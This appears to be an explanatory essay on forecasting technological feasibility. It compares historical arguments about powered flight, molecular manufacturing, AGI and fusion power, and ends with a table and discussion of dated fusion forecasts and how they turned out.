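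The scaling law is correct for machines of the same design, and Newcomb was careful to limit it to those. The Wrights had seen its effect as boys, when bigger copies of a toy helicopter flew worse. But the law shows only that flying gets harder with size, not the size at which it becomes impossible, which a forecaster needs to know. Newcomb asked whether a machine of any size could support a person and said that one might well hesitate to answer yes, but he did not calculate the limit. There was already evidence that the limit was higher than he feared. In the 1890s the inventor Hiram Maxim had built an 8,000-pound machine that lifted itself off the ground, then crashed because its operators could not balance it. Newcomb knew of Maxim's experiments, but he took Maxim's failure to follow them up as evidence that the difficulties were insurmountable.

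He also reasoned about a poor design. In the 1901 article he wrote that there might be hope if a metal sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick could be as stiff as a board, weigh no more than a ton, and be strong enough for a light, powerful engine. In aluminium, the sheet's 0.4 cubic metres would weigh about 1.1 tonnes, so weight was hardly the problem. The Wrights got stiffness from geometry, by setting two light, cloth-covered wings one above the other and bracing them with struts and wires. They adapted this layout from the engineer Octave Chanute.

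Newcomb also worried about landing. He pictured the pilot moving at several hundred feet per second and wrote that "Once he stops he falls a dead mass." The Wrights' first powered flight had an airspeed of just over 45 feet per second. An aeroplane can glide when its engine stops, and the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had been gliding from the early 1890s until a crash killed him in 1896.

In the same month as Newcomb's first article, Wilbur Wright made his own feasibility argument in a Chicago talk, reprinted in Wright and Wright's *The Early History of the Airplane*. He sorted the difficulties into wings, power, and balance and steering. He said engineers had already partly solved the first two, and the age of flying machines would arrive once somebody worked out how to balance and steer. This was much closer to the truth than Newcomb's account, but he was too optimistic about the wings.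 The brothers had used published tables to design their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, including the pilot, in a 15-mile-an-hour wind. According to NASA, it could barely lift its own 100 pounds.

Three errors in the Wright brothers' lift calculation multiplied together. Lift is proportional to a constant called the Smeaton coefficient, to the square of the wind speed, and to a lift coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The accepted Smeaton coefficient was 0.005, but the brothers decided that 0.0033 was nearer the truth, which multiplies the predicted lift by 0.66. Their wind gauge read about 15% too high, and correcting the squared wind speed multiplies the prediction by 0.76. They also found Lilienthal's lift coefficient for small angles nearly 50% too large, and correcting it multiplies the prediction by about 0.67. Together, the corrections reduce the prediction to about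 a third of the original, which matches the lift the glider had shown.

The brothers then built a wind tunnel and made their own tables. According to NASA, they tried between 100 and 200 model wings in late 1901 and studied about 30 of the best in detail. They used these measurements to design their 1902 glider, which flew as they expected, and they made nearly 1,000 glides with it that autumn. Its control system, which combined twisting wings with a movable rudder, also worked. Most of what they needed was therefore already working when they designed the powered machine that winter.

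Even so, the margin was thin. Wright and Wright recall their alarm when Chanute mentioned that designers usually allowed for a 20% loss of power in transmission. They had allowed for only 5%, and the difference would have used up their whole surplus. They checked by hanging bags of sand from a drive chain and measuring the extra weight needed to move it, which again gave 5%. They were also lucky with the engine. They had asked for 8 horsepower and their homemade motor gave 12, so they could strengthen the machine and let its weight rise from about 550 pounds to 750 or more. The machine's longest flight on 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. After Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's "demonstration" against him.

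### Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing would build objects by mechanically guiding molecules into place, putting every atom where the designer wanted it. The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed it in a 1981 paper, and in 1986 he gave the name "assembler" to a device that could bond atoms into almost any stable pattern. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* worked out the engineering in detail. The Foresight Institute, which promotes the idea, gives this history in *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. Drexler argued that known physics and chemistry allow such machines, and that living cells already contain something similar, since ribosomes build proteins by joining amino acids in the order that genes specify.

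Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, objected to Drexler's assemblers in 2001 and again in an exchange of letters with him in 2003. He argued that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, so an assembler would need a finger for each of them, and there would be no room for so many fingers. He also said the atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. They would carry a reactive molecule to the right spot and let ordinary chemistry form the bond. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for readers interested in cryonics, points out that Drexler had never denied the need for many reactions, special tools and error correction. He and Smalley disagreed about the more basic question of whether mechanical positioning could direct chemistry in the way Drexler needed.

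The best outside assessment is the US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). Congress had asked the council to judge whether molecular self-assembly was feasible, and its committee chose to consider Drexler's broader idea too. The committee accepted that his arguments used established science, but found them hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key concepts. A model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it, and the tools for building these structures did not exist. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions such systems would achieve, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency.

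Error rate and speed matter because a large object has so many parts. Suppose a machine places a billion molecules one at a time. If it makes one error per million placements, the object will contain about 1,000 errors, and at one placement a second it will take about 32 years to build. A useful factory would have to be far faster and more accurate, or run vast numbers of machines in parallel and correct their mistakes. Drexler had calculated that a factory could do this, but he had no machine on which to measure either rate.

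The committee compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to modern studies of space elevators. Tsiolkovsky was right, so the comparison was not necessarily a criticism, but the first satellite went up 54 years after his paper, and nobody has built a space elevator. The committee's own forty-year figure was for a different route, lithography, which prints patterns on silicon. The committee extrapolated that if the smallest feature in mass production kept halving every five years, atomic-scale lithography would reach industry in about that time, but it warned that silicon transistors would stop working before they shrank that far.

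Nelson and Shipbaugh also thought that much basic research was needed before anyone could realistically assess the long-term prospects of molecular manufacturing, in *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, a study for the research institute RAND. According to the physicist Richard Jones in *Against nanoethics*, Nordmann saw the same slide from "if" to "then" in talk of molecular manufacturing, and wanted an academy of science to report on whether the technology was a real possibility.

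In 2026 researchers demonstrated some of the chemistry by using a scanning tunnelling microscope to transfer pairs of carbon atoms from specially made molecules to chosen sites on a silicon surface. They placed pairs in patterns and joined successive pairs into short chains. Related experiments have added and removed single silicon atoms at 4 degrees above absolute zero. So Smalley was wrong if he meant that nobody could direct the formation of a strong bond by positioning molecules. The results put a few critical parts on rung 3 of the ladder, 45 years after Drexler's first paper. They do not yet establish the speeds and error rates of a factory, which the committee had called unpredictable.

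### What made an argument informative

These cases suggest that an argument on paper is a good forecast when feasibility depends on a single quantity that physicists can calculate from measured constants, the conclusion holds despite large errors, few necessary parts are missing, and someone is committed to building the technology. The table compares four arguments on these points.

| Argument | Deciding quantity | Room for error | Still missing | Builder | What followed |
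|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, 1934 | Neutrons released per neutron absorbed, not measured | Unknown | A suitable element | None | A reactor in 1942, after the discovery of fission |
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | Critical mass, partly guessed | About 1,000-fold for a deliverable bomb | Separated uranium-235 | Britain, then the United States | A bomb in 1945 |
| The Wrights, winter of 1902–03 | Power needed against power available, mostly measured | Less than 15% | Engine and propellers | The brothers themselves | Flight in December 1903 |
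| Drexler, 1992 | Several, not measured | Unknown in practice | Most of the tools | None on a comparable scale | A few reactions in laboratories by 2026 |

None of the conditions is strictly necessary. Frisch and Peierls guessed their most important constant, and the Wrights' first calculations failed even though they used published measurements. Different authorities' measurements for the simplest case, wind striking a flat plate head-on, varied by 50%. A forecaster should therefore check how closely independent measurements of a constant agree, not just whether someone has measured it.

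Flight and Fermi's reactor both succeeded without a wide margin. They had only a few per cent to spare, which was enough because their builders had measured so carefully. The margin has to be compared with the likely error, and a rough estimate with a very large margin can be safer than a good measurement with a small one. Suppose an estimate is typically off by a factor of 10, meaning that a tenfold error is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, and the conclusion fails only if the true figure is more than 1,000 times the estimate. That requires an error of three standard deviations, which has a chance of about 0.1%. With a typical error of 10% and a margin of 15%, the chance of failure is about 7%. If the typical error is 50% and the margin is still 15%, the conclusion fails more than a third of the time.

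Counting the missing parts is not a very reliable way to judge how close an invention is, because one part that nobody has ever made in quantity can easily be harder to produce than several that a machine shop could make. In 1940 the uranium bomb lacked little besides pure uranium-235, but producing it took a new industry. The Wrights lacked an engine and propellers, and a mechanic in their workshop had the engine running in six weeks.

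A builder's willingness to spend money mattered far less for flight than for the bomb. Maxim spent $100,000 before he gave up, and the French government paid for Clément Ader's machine, which failed. The Wrights paid for their experiments out of what they could afford for recreation. Money did not help much while the people spending it had no good way to balance an aircraft. For the bomb, separating the uranium was expensive, and there was no cheap way to find out whether it could be done at scale. Commitment also depends partly on the argument. Frisch and Peierls gave officials one alarming number in the middle of a war, whereas Drexler gave them a long research programme. Nobody has put as much effort into molecular manufacturing as went into the bomb, so Drexler's slow progress is weak evidence that it is infeasible.

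Three famous cases cannot establish a rule, and it is easy to find conditions that fit them once the outcomes are known. The comparison between Szilard in 1934 and the physicists of 1939 is probably the most trustworthy evidence here, because the idea was the same and the main difference was a measurement.

### Two kinds of impossibility

A critic can reject a perpetual-motion machine that does useful work without looking at the drawings. The machine would have to create energy, and the conservation of energy rules that out whatever the design or materials. This argument can fail only if the law is wrong or if the machine has a source of energy that the critic missed. The Wrights recalled that before they flew, the public put people who believed in flying in the same class as inventors of perpetual motion, but the conservation of energy does not rule out flight.

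Newcomb's argument rested on the materials and designs of 1903. To show that no combination of known substances could fly, he would have had to consider every combination, but he considered only a handful. Rutherford's warning was also about methods, since nobody in 1933 thought that conservation of energy forbade atomic power. Smalley's objection was about a particular kind of manipulator. Objections to quantum computers based on decoherence, the loss of fragile quantum states to the surroundings, are mostly about methods too. A forecaster can take such an argument seriously as a description of current obstacles, but should expect it to weaken as people find new materials and designs.

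Newcomb compared flight to the ancient problems of squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting an angle, which mathematicians had proved impossible. Even those proofs apply only to constructions with a compass and an unmarked ruler, and someone who puts two marks on the ruler can trisect any angle.

An argument based on the limits of materials can still hold for a long time if known materials fall far enough short of what is needed. In the same essay, Newcomb dismissed the idea of a balloon that floats because it has a vacuum inside, on the ground that no known substance could withstand the pressure of the air. He was right. A thin hollow sphere can float only if its wall weighs no more than the air it displaces, which limits the ratio of thickness to radius. An aluminium sphere at this limit would buckle at about a fiftieth of atmospheric pressure, whatever its size, and a diamond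 one at about a fifth. Engineers have since proposed honeycomb walls that might be stiff enough, but nobody has flown a vacuum balloon.

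## What do working examples in nature prove?

A critic who calls a technology impossible is wrong if something in nature already does the same job. Supporters of fusion power point to the Sun, early supporters of flying machines pointed to birds, and people who expect AGI point to the human brain. An existence proof, in this sense, is a working example, usually from nature, that people take to show that a technology is possible.

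Before relying on a natural example, a forecaster should ask whether it performs the same function as the proposed machine, at the same scale, under the same conditions, and at a cost that someone paying for a machine would accept. The forecaster should also ask whether people could repeat the process that produced it. If any answer is no, the example can still establish that some reaction or behaviour is physically possible, but the case for the machine needs other evidence.

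### The Sun and the reactor

The Sun releases roughly 280 watts per cubic metre at its centre. ITER, the international experimental reactor under construction in France, is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from about 840 cubic metres of hot fuel. That is roughly 600,000 watts per cubic metre, or about 2,000 times as much as the Sun. Even a resting person gives off more than 1,000 watts per cubic metre. The Sun is bright because it is enormous, and matching ITER's output would take a cube of its core about 120 metres on each side.

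The Sun burns slowly because its fuel is ordinary hydrogen. When two protons meet, they fuse only if one of them turns into a neutron at that moment, which is so rare that a typical proton in the core goes billions of years before fusing. Reactor designers therefore use deuterium and tritium, which fuse far more readily. But they have to heat this fuel to 100 million degrees or more, while the centre of the Sun is at about 15 million. They also need magnets or lasers to confine the fuel, which the Sun does with its own gravity, and they have to manufacture the tritium because hardly any occurs naturally.

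So the Sun is a poor match for a fusion power station in scale, conditions and process, and only a partial match in function, since a power station has to deliver electricity that somebody will buy. The Sun proves that nuclei can fuse, but not that a machine can use the reaction to generate power. Since hardly anybody doubts that nuclei can fuse, the example adds little to a forecast of fusion power today.

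Birds were a closer match for aircraft, since they fly through the same air against the same gravity. But the heaviest flying birds weigh less than 20 kilograms, and the Wrights' machine weighed about 340. Newcomb's doubts were about that difference in size, so the example of birds did not answer them. Engineers also did not need to copy the way birds flap their wings.

### Copying the brain, or copying evolution

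The brain is a much better existence proof for AGI than the Sun is for fusion power. It performs the right function because human performance is the standard for AGI. It weighs less than 1.5 kilograms, works at body temperature and uses about 20 watts, all of which would be very acceptable in a machine. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about whether people could repeat the process or find another one.

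In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) gives two arguments that people could build human-level AI. In his emulation argument, he assumes that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that obey laws. He also assumes that people will before long be able to simulate the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and that such an emulation would be human-level AI. He concludes that human-level AI will exist before long unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

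Some objections to this argument are weaker than they seem. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that the brain depends on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can carry out. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build something that uses the same processes, since the argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. The philosopher John Searle has argued that an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside because he measures intelligence purely by behaviour. He takes more seriously the possibility that something nonphysical influences the brain, though he sees little evidence for it.

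The weak point for a forecaster is the phrase "before long". Chalmers supports the second premise partly with the claim that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes. That claim is about what is possible, and it would be equally true whether scanning a brain in enough detail took ten years or a thousand to achieve. Support for the timing has to come from the general progress of neuroscience and computing. Chalmers is careful to define "before long" as "within centuries" and to give his own dates separately. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

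Chalmers's shorter, evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, can probably produce it too, and much faster. He notes that an opponent might say evolution needed enormous luck. He responds with a reworded premise, that evolution produced this intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". The rewording makes the argument clearer but leaves open whether the premise is true.

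### How lucky was evolution?

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, explain why it is difficult to rule out that evolution produced intelligence by luck. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, every civilisation that studies its past will find that evolution produced intelligence, because the planets where it failed have nobody to look. This is an observation selection effect. If it applies, human existence is no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

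Whether the evolution of human intelligence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. One of them learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone in the heads world would be in those rooms, but only 1% of people in the tails world would be, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. The same rule doesn't favor either hypothesis about evolution, because all intelligent observers would find that intelligence had evolved, whether it evolves easily or rarely.

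The self-indication assumption adds that her own existence favours hypotheses with more observers. That makes tails 100 times as likely before she learns anything about her room, and the two effects cancel once she does. In the case of evolution, someone who began equally confident in the easy and hard scenarios would come to consider the easy one 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. A shift that large could overwhelm even very strong biological evidence against it. People who distrust such a strong conclusion from so little observation will want other support, and Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that counts even without the self-indication assumption.

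Other clever animals provide some evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal is not absurdly hard. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses independently evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use, and crows and elephants also became clever on their own branches. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in the observers' own line, so it does not account for these other cases. However, they don't show how hard it was for nervous systems to originate, because all these animals inherited them, or how hard the last stretch to human level was, because no other surviving species has covered it. Evolution might never have been able to extend the design of an octopus's brain that far.

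The timing of intelligence's evolution on Earth is also evidence about how difficult it was. Shulman and Bostrom use estimates that Earth can support life for about 5.5 billion years in total, of which about 1.1 billion, or a fifth, remain. Suppose intelligence required a sequence of n "hard steps", each expected to take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. The chance of completing them all in time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among the rare planets that succeed, the share that finish in the first 80% of the period is therefore 0.8ⁿ. This is 21% for seven steps, about 1% for twenty, and about two in ten billion for a hundred, so evolution probably did not need as many as a hundred hard steps.

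But the timing limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. With a single step, the share is 80% even if that step succeeds on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Engineers building AI can ignore the lucky event if it was the origin of life, because a computer does not need living cells, but they might have to solve the same problem if it was something about neurons. The model also implies that probably at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since the ancestors of people and chimpanzees separated.

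Even if evolution was not lucky, repeating it on a computer could take an infeasible amount of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time, a deliberately high figure that allows 10²⁴ for insects and raises the total tenfold to cover other animals. If simulating each neuron takes 1,000 operations per second, simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10³⁷ operations per second. Depending on how detailed the neuron model is, the figure ranges from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest computer at the time could perform 10¹⁶, and with a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, reaching 10³⁷ would take about 140 years. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom cannot say whether that would save 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten. Saving 5 would still leave a wait of more than a century, while saving 25 would have made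 the project feasible in 2012.

None of this affects the emulation argument. A brain is available for study whether or not its origin was a fluke.

### Does the brain's complexity matter?

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence about how hard AGI is to build. He was responding to the common view that the brain shows AGI to be possible but is too complex and poorly understood for anybody to match soon. Suppose a simple artificial neural network ten times the size of a brain would be enough for AGI. Brains would still be compact and intricate, because a brain ten times larger would need far more energy and would hardly fit through the birth canal. A longer childhood would give an animal more time to learn, but also more chances to die before it reproduced. Evolution would therefore favour built-in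 instincts and clever shortcuts even if a big, simple design worked just as well. A complex brain is about equally likely whether AGI is easy or hard, so by Bayes' rule, observing one should barely change the odds.

This seems right about AI in general, but not about brain emulation. Anyone who plans to copy the brain has to deal with whatever complexity it has, so the objection Kokotajlo rejects is still a good one against emulation.

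He also thought an objection could succeed if it named a specific property of the brain and showed both that AGI needs it and that engineers would not obtain it soon. His example was learning from little data. A person can learn to run a company from far fewer examples than a neural network would need, and by the time the network had enough experience, the world might have changed. Kokotajlo considered this a good argument but was not persuaded, partly because people in 1895 could have made a similar argument about birds' energy efficiency, which aircraft turned out not to need.

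The history of flight gives Kokotajlo's argument only limited support. He collected figures on old engines and found that powered flight arrived around the time engines matched bird muscle in power-to-weight ratio. He infers that engines determined which decade powered flight was invented in, while insight and experiment determined who invented it. (Some forecasters similarly use the brain's computing power to estimate when AGI will arrive.) But Maxim's machine had enough power to lift itself in the 1890s and still crashed for lack of control. Kokotajlo calls the precedent weak evidence and wants to see other cases in which people tried to match something biological.

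### Two arguments that machines cannot match it

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith defend their earlier book's claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They agree that the brain is entirely physical, but they argue that a computer can only run a mathematical model, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a brain in its surroundings.

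Landgrebe and Smith's main mathematical argument is that human life is not ergodic. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. Their example of a process that is not ergodic is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 is 1.05. But a single player who keeps going typically loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95. Machine learning relies on new situations resembling the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that in human affairs they never resemble it closely enough, so success on past data does not guarantee success on new data. They also argue that simulating the brain's physics would not help, because nobody could measure the starting state of its roughly 10²⁶ particles.

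In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist and philosopher Rapaport (2023) argues that Landgrebe and Smith claim no method for modelling complex systems is possible, but their evidence shows only that none is known. They compare AGI to a perpetual-motion machine, yet they cite no law that AGI would break. Rapaport also questions whether such a model would have to be perfect, since people get by with partial knowledge and make mistakes, and AGI only has to fall within the human range.

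Rapaport's argument is stronger. People also learn from a past that differs from the future, so the lack of a guarantee does not by itself distinguish them from machines. Chalmers's emulation needs only to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, which is a much lower standard than tracking every particle. Landgrebe and Smith's book also claimed that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation, but by July 2023 Rapaport could reply that ChatGPT was arguably doing that.

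In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith also attack the test scores that people cite as evidence of general ability. They report that OpenAI audited 138 problems in a popular programming test and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models had evidently memorised answers, which would inflate their scores, but some of the tests rejected correct solutions, which would lower them. Bad tests make it harder to know what a machine can do, but they do not make it more likely that AGI is impossible.

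Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) posed a more precise challenge in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that thinking is a form of computation and that some program would behave like a person, but ask whether an engineer could find such a program by learning from examples. Their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has flawless records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. She needs only a reasonable chance of finding a program, below some maximum size, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than guessing would.

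Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this task is intractable, meaning that the resources it requires grow faster than any fixed power of n, the length of the description of a situation. If n is 100, for example, n³ is a million, but with exponential growth, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. They conclude that human-like AI within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely.

The proof works by contradiction. It uses a problem in which a solver receives examples with yes-or-no answers. The solver is guaranteed that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and must say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. She could conclude that a perfect program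 exists if the result beat guessing, and that none exists if her attempts repeatedly failed. This would solve an intractable problem quickly, so her method cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies the gap in the proof. The contradiction arises only if the learning method works on every set of examples that a computer could efficiently generate, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. A method that learned human behaviour but failed on artificial puzzles would not produce the contradiction. Guerzhoy points out that replacing "AGI" with "recognising the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection, would leave the mathematics unchanged, though neural networks learned to do that years ago. The same proof would also apply to telling dark pictures from bright ones.

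This reply refutes the proof, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does. A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. It would also have to account for the built-in biases of learning systems, which can make them good at one kind of data and bad at others.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from the existence of people. If no physical process can tractably produce beings with human-level language, then either Earth was exponentially lucky or P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but Guerzhoy finds it easier to believe than the luck. The choice is less clear than he suggests, because observers would find themselves on a lucky planet however rare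 such planets were. His argument also applies only to van Rooij and colleagues' broader claim that creating human-level minds is inherently intractable, and not to their theorem, since evolution did not build brains by studying records of human behaviour.

### A technology without a natural example

Quantum computing has no accepted example in nature. Atoms and molecules obey quantum mechanics, but nobody has found a natural object that carries out a long, error-corrected quantum calculation. Penrose's proposal that the brain uses quantum processes has few supporters, and the processes he proposes would go beyond what even a quantum computer can do. The original case for large quantum computers therefore had to rest on theory alone.

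The lack of a natural example is only weak evidence that a technology is infeasible, though. Nobody knew of a natural fission reactor when Fermi's team started theirs in 1942. Thirty years later, French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained chain reactions about two billion years ago.

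## What was forecast for fusion power, and what happened?

Of the three technologies, fusion power has the longest record of dated forecasts. Forecasters rarely had to argue that it was physically possible, because by the end of 1952 they could point to both the Sun and a hydrogen bomb. They did not know whether anyone could hold the hot fuel together long enough to get useful energy from it. In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, worked out how hot the fuel had to be and how long it had to be held together. Physicists still measure their progress against his conditions.

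### Lawson's conditions

When a deuterium nucleus fuses with a tritium nucleus, the reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts. About a fifth of this goes to an alpha particle and the rest to a neutron. The alpha particle is electrically charged, so it can stay in the fuel and heat it, but the neutron flies out. The fuel also loses energy by giving off X-rays and leaking heat. The fuel ignites when the alpha particles alone make up for these losses, so it no longer needs outside heating.

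Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, retrace Lawson's reasoning. Lawson first found that the fuel must reach a minimum temperature of about 50 million degrees Celsius. Below it, the fuel loses more energy as X-rays than it gains from alpha particles, however well a machine confines it. This minimum doesn't depend on density, because the heating and the loss both grow with the square of the density. Physicists usually give the temperature as 4.3 kiloelectronvolts (keV), where 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees.

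His second result was that, at a given temperature, the energy gain depends on the density multiplied by the time for which the fuel keeps its heat. Dense fuel fuses quickly and can afford to cool quickly, while thin fuel has to stay hot for longer. Multiplying by the temperature as well gives the triple product, a single number that physicists use to compare machines. For a steadily heated plasma (a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei), the triple product needed for a given gain is

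nTτ = 3T² / [(f + 1/Q) × R × E/4 − C√T]

Here n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature and τ is the confinement time, which is roughly how long the plasma would take to cool if the heating stopped. E is the energy per reaction, f is the fifth of it that goes to the alpha particle, R measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, and C√T accounts for the X-rays. Q is the fusion gain, counting only the heating that the fuel absorbs. At 15 keV, or about 175 million degrees, the formula gives these values:

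| Goal | Triple product needed at 15 keV (keV·seconds per cubic metre) |
|---|---|
| Q = 1 | 0.5 × 10²¹ |
| Q = 10 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Ignition | 3.0 × 10²¹ |

A magnetic fusion machine might hold 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, about 250,000 times fewer than the molecules in the same volume of air. At 15 keV, that plasma would ignite if it kept its heat for two seconds. In the National Ignition Facility's laser fusion shot of December 2022, the burn lasted 90 trillionths of a second, according to Kritcher's *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (2023), but the laser had compressed the fuel to more than 100 billion times the density in the magnetic example.

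These values assume pure fuel at a uniform temperature, and real machines need somewhat higher ones. Raising Q from 1 to 10 takes about four times the triple product, but reaching ignition from there takes only about 50% more. A machine that misses its confinement target by a third can therefore miss its gain target by a much larger fraction.

A high triple product can also be misleading, because extra density or confinement time cannot make up for a low temperature. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) gives the example of MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. MagLIF's triple product passed 10²¹, about enough for breakeven in a magnetic machine at 20 keV, but its fuel was at 2.6 keV, which is too cold to ignite at any density.

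### From the fuel to the price of electricity

"Breakeven" and "ignition" each have several meanings. In August 2021 the National Ignition Facility produced 1.37 megajoules of fusion energy from a 1.92-megajoule laser shot. The gain was 0.72 relative to the laser energy, but 5.8 relative to the energy the fuel capsule absorbed. The shot met nine versions of Lawson's criterion for ignition. The Livermore physicist Omar Hurricane explains that it did not officially count as ignition because the Department of Energy had adopted a definition, used by a US National Academy of Sciences committee in 1997, that required more fusion energy than laser energy. A forecast of ignition by the end of 2021 could therefore have been right or wrong depending on the definition.

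Neither figure includes the electricity that runs the machine. Suppose half of the electricity used by a plant's heating system reaches the fuel as heat, and the plant converts 40% of its total heat output into electricity. For each megawatt of heat that reaches the fuel, the plant then uses 2 megawatts of electricity and generates 0.4 × (Q + 1) megawatts.

| Q | Electricity generated (MW) | Used for heating (MW) | Left over (MW) |
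|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 8.4 | 2 | 6.4 |

This imaginary plant needs a Q of 4 to power its own heating, before counting magnets, pumps and refrigeration. Lasers waste more electricity than most other heating systems, so they need a higher Q. If the plant used a laser that was 10% efficient, it would need a Q of 24 to power the laser. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical power will probably require a Q of at least 20 with magnets and at least 100 with lasers.

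A plant that passes this test can still be too expensive. Suppose it costs $6 billion, sells 400 megawatts, and must earn 8% of its cost each year to repay its investors. To cover that alone, it has to charge about $150 per megawatt-hour if it runs 90% of the time, or about $275 if it runs half the time. Reliability could easily be a problem, because a failure inside the plasma chamber could shut a reactor down for months of repairs, as the UCLA engineer Mohamed Abdou warns in TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Cost is one reason most private companies have chosen designs that have achieved lower temperatures and confinement than the leading machines. They expect those designs to be cheaper or easier for the public to accept.

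### Dated forecasts and their outcomes

The forecasts in the table refer to very different milestones, from a reaction in a laboratory to a working power plant.

| Made in | Forecast or claim | Milestone it meant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Juan Perón: Argentina has achieved controlled fusion | A controlled reaction | False |
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha: a method of controlled release within two decades | A usable source of energy, though he did not define it | No such source by 1975 |
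| 1958 | Harwell: ZETA has probably produced thermonuclear fusion | Fusion caused by heat | Retracted within four months |
| 1980 | US Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act: an engineering device by 1990 and a demonstration plant around 2000 | A test machine, then a prototype plant | Neither built |
| 2006 | US National Ignition Campaign: ignition by September 2012 | More fusion energy than laser energy | December 2022 |
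| 2006 | ITER: first plasma in 2016 | The machine switched on | Now planned for 2034 |
| 2014 | Lockheed Martin: a compact prototype in about five years | A prototype reactor | None by 2019 or since |
| 2021 | Commonwealth Fusion Systems: SPARC's net energy by 2025 | Q above 1 | Under construction in 2026 |
| 2021 | Helion: Polaris could show net electricity as soon as 2024 | More electricity out than in | Goal dropped |
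| 2023 | Helion: power for Microsoft by 2028 | Commercial supply | Pending, with full power now expected by the end of 2030 |

President Perón of Argentina announced in March 1951 that the physicist Ronald Richter had achieved controlled fusion in a secret laboratory on an island in Patagonia. He predicted that people would one day buy the energy in bottles, like milk. In 1952 a panel of Argentine scientists visited with their own radiation detectors and found no sign of nuclear reactions, and the government closed the project. The announcement also prompted the American physicist Lyman Spitzer to think about confining plasma with magnets and to invent the stellarator, a type of fusion machine still in use.

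Bhabha, who led India's atomic energy programme, made his prediction while presiding over the first United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy. He must have meant a source of power, because he went on to say that it would solve the world's energy problems for good. By that standard the forecast failed, and it would have failed even with a deadline fifty years later. On a more generous reading he was right, because an experiment at Los Alamos produced thermonuclear fusion in 1958.

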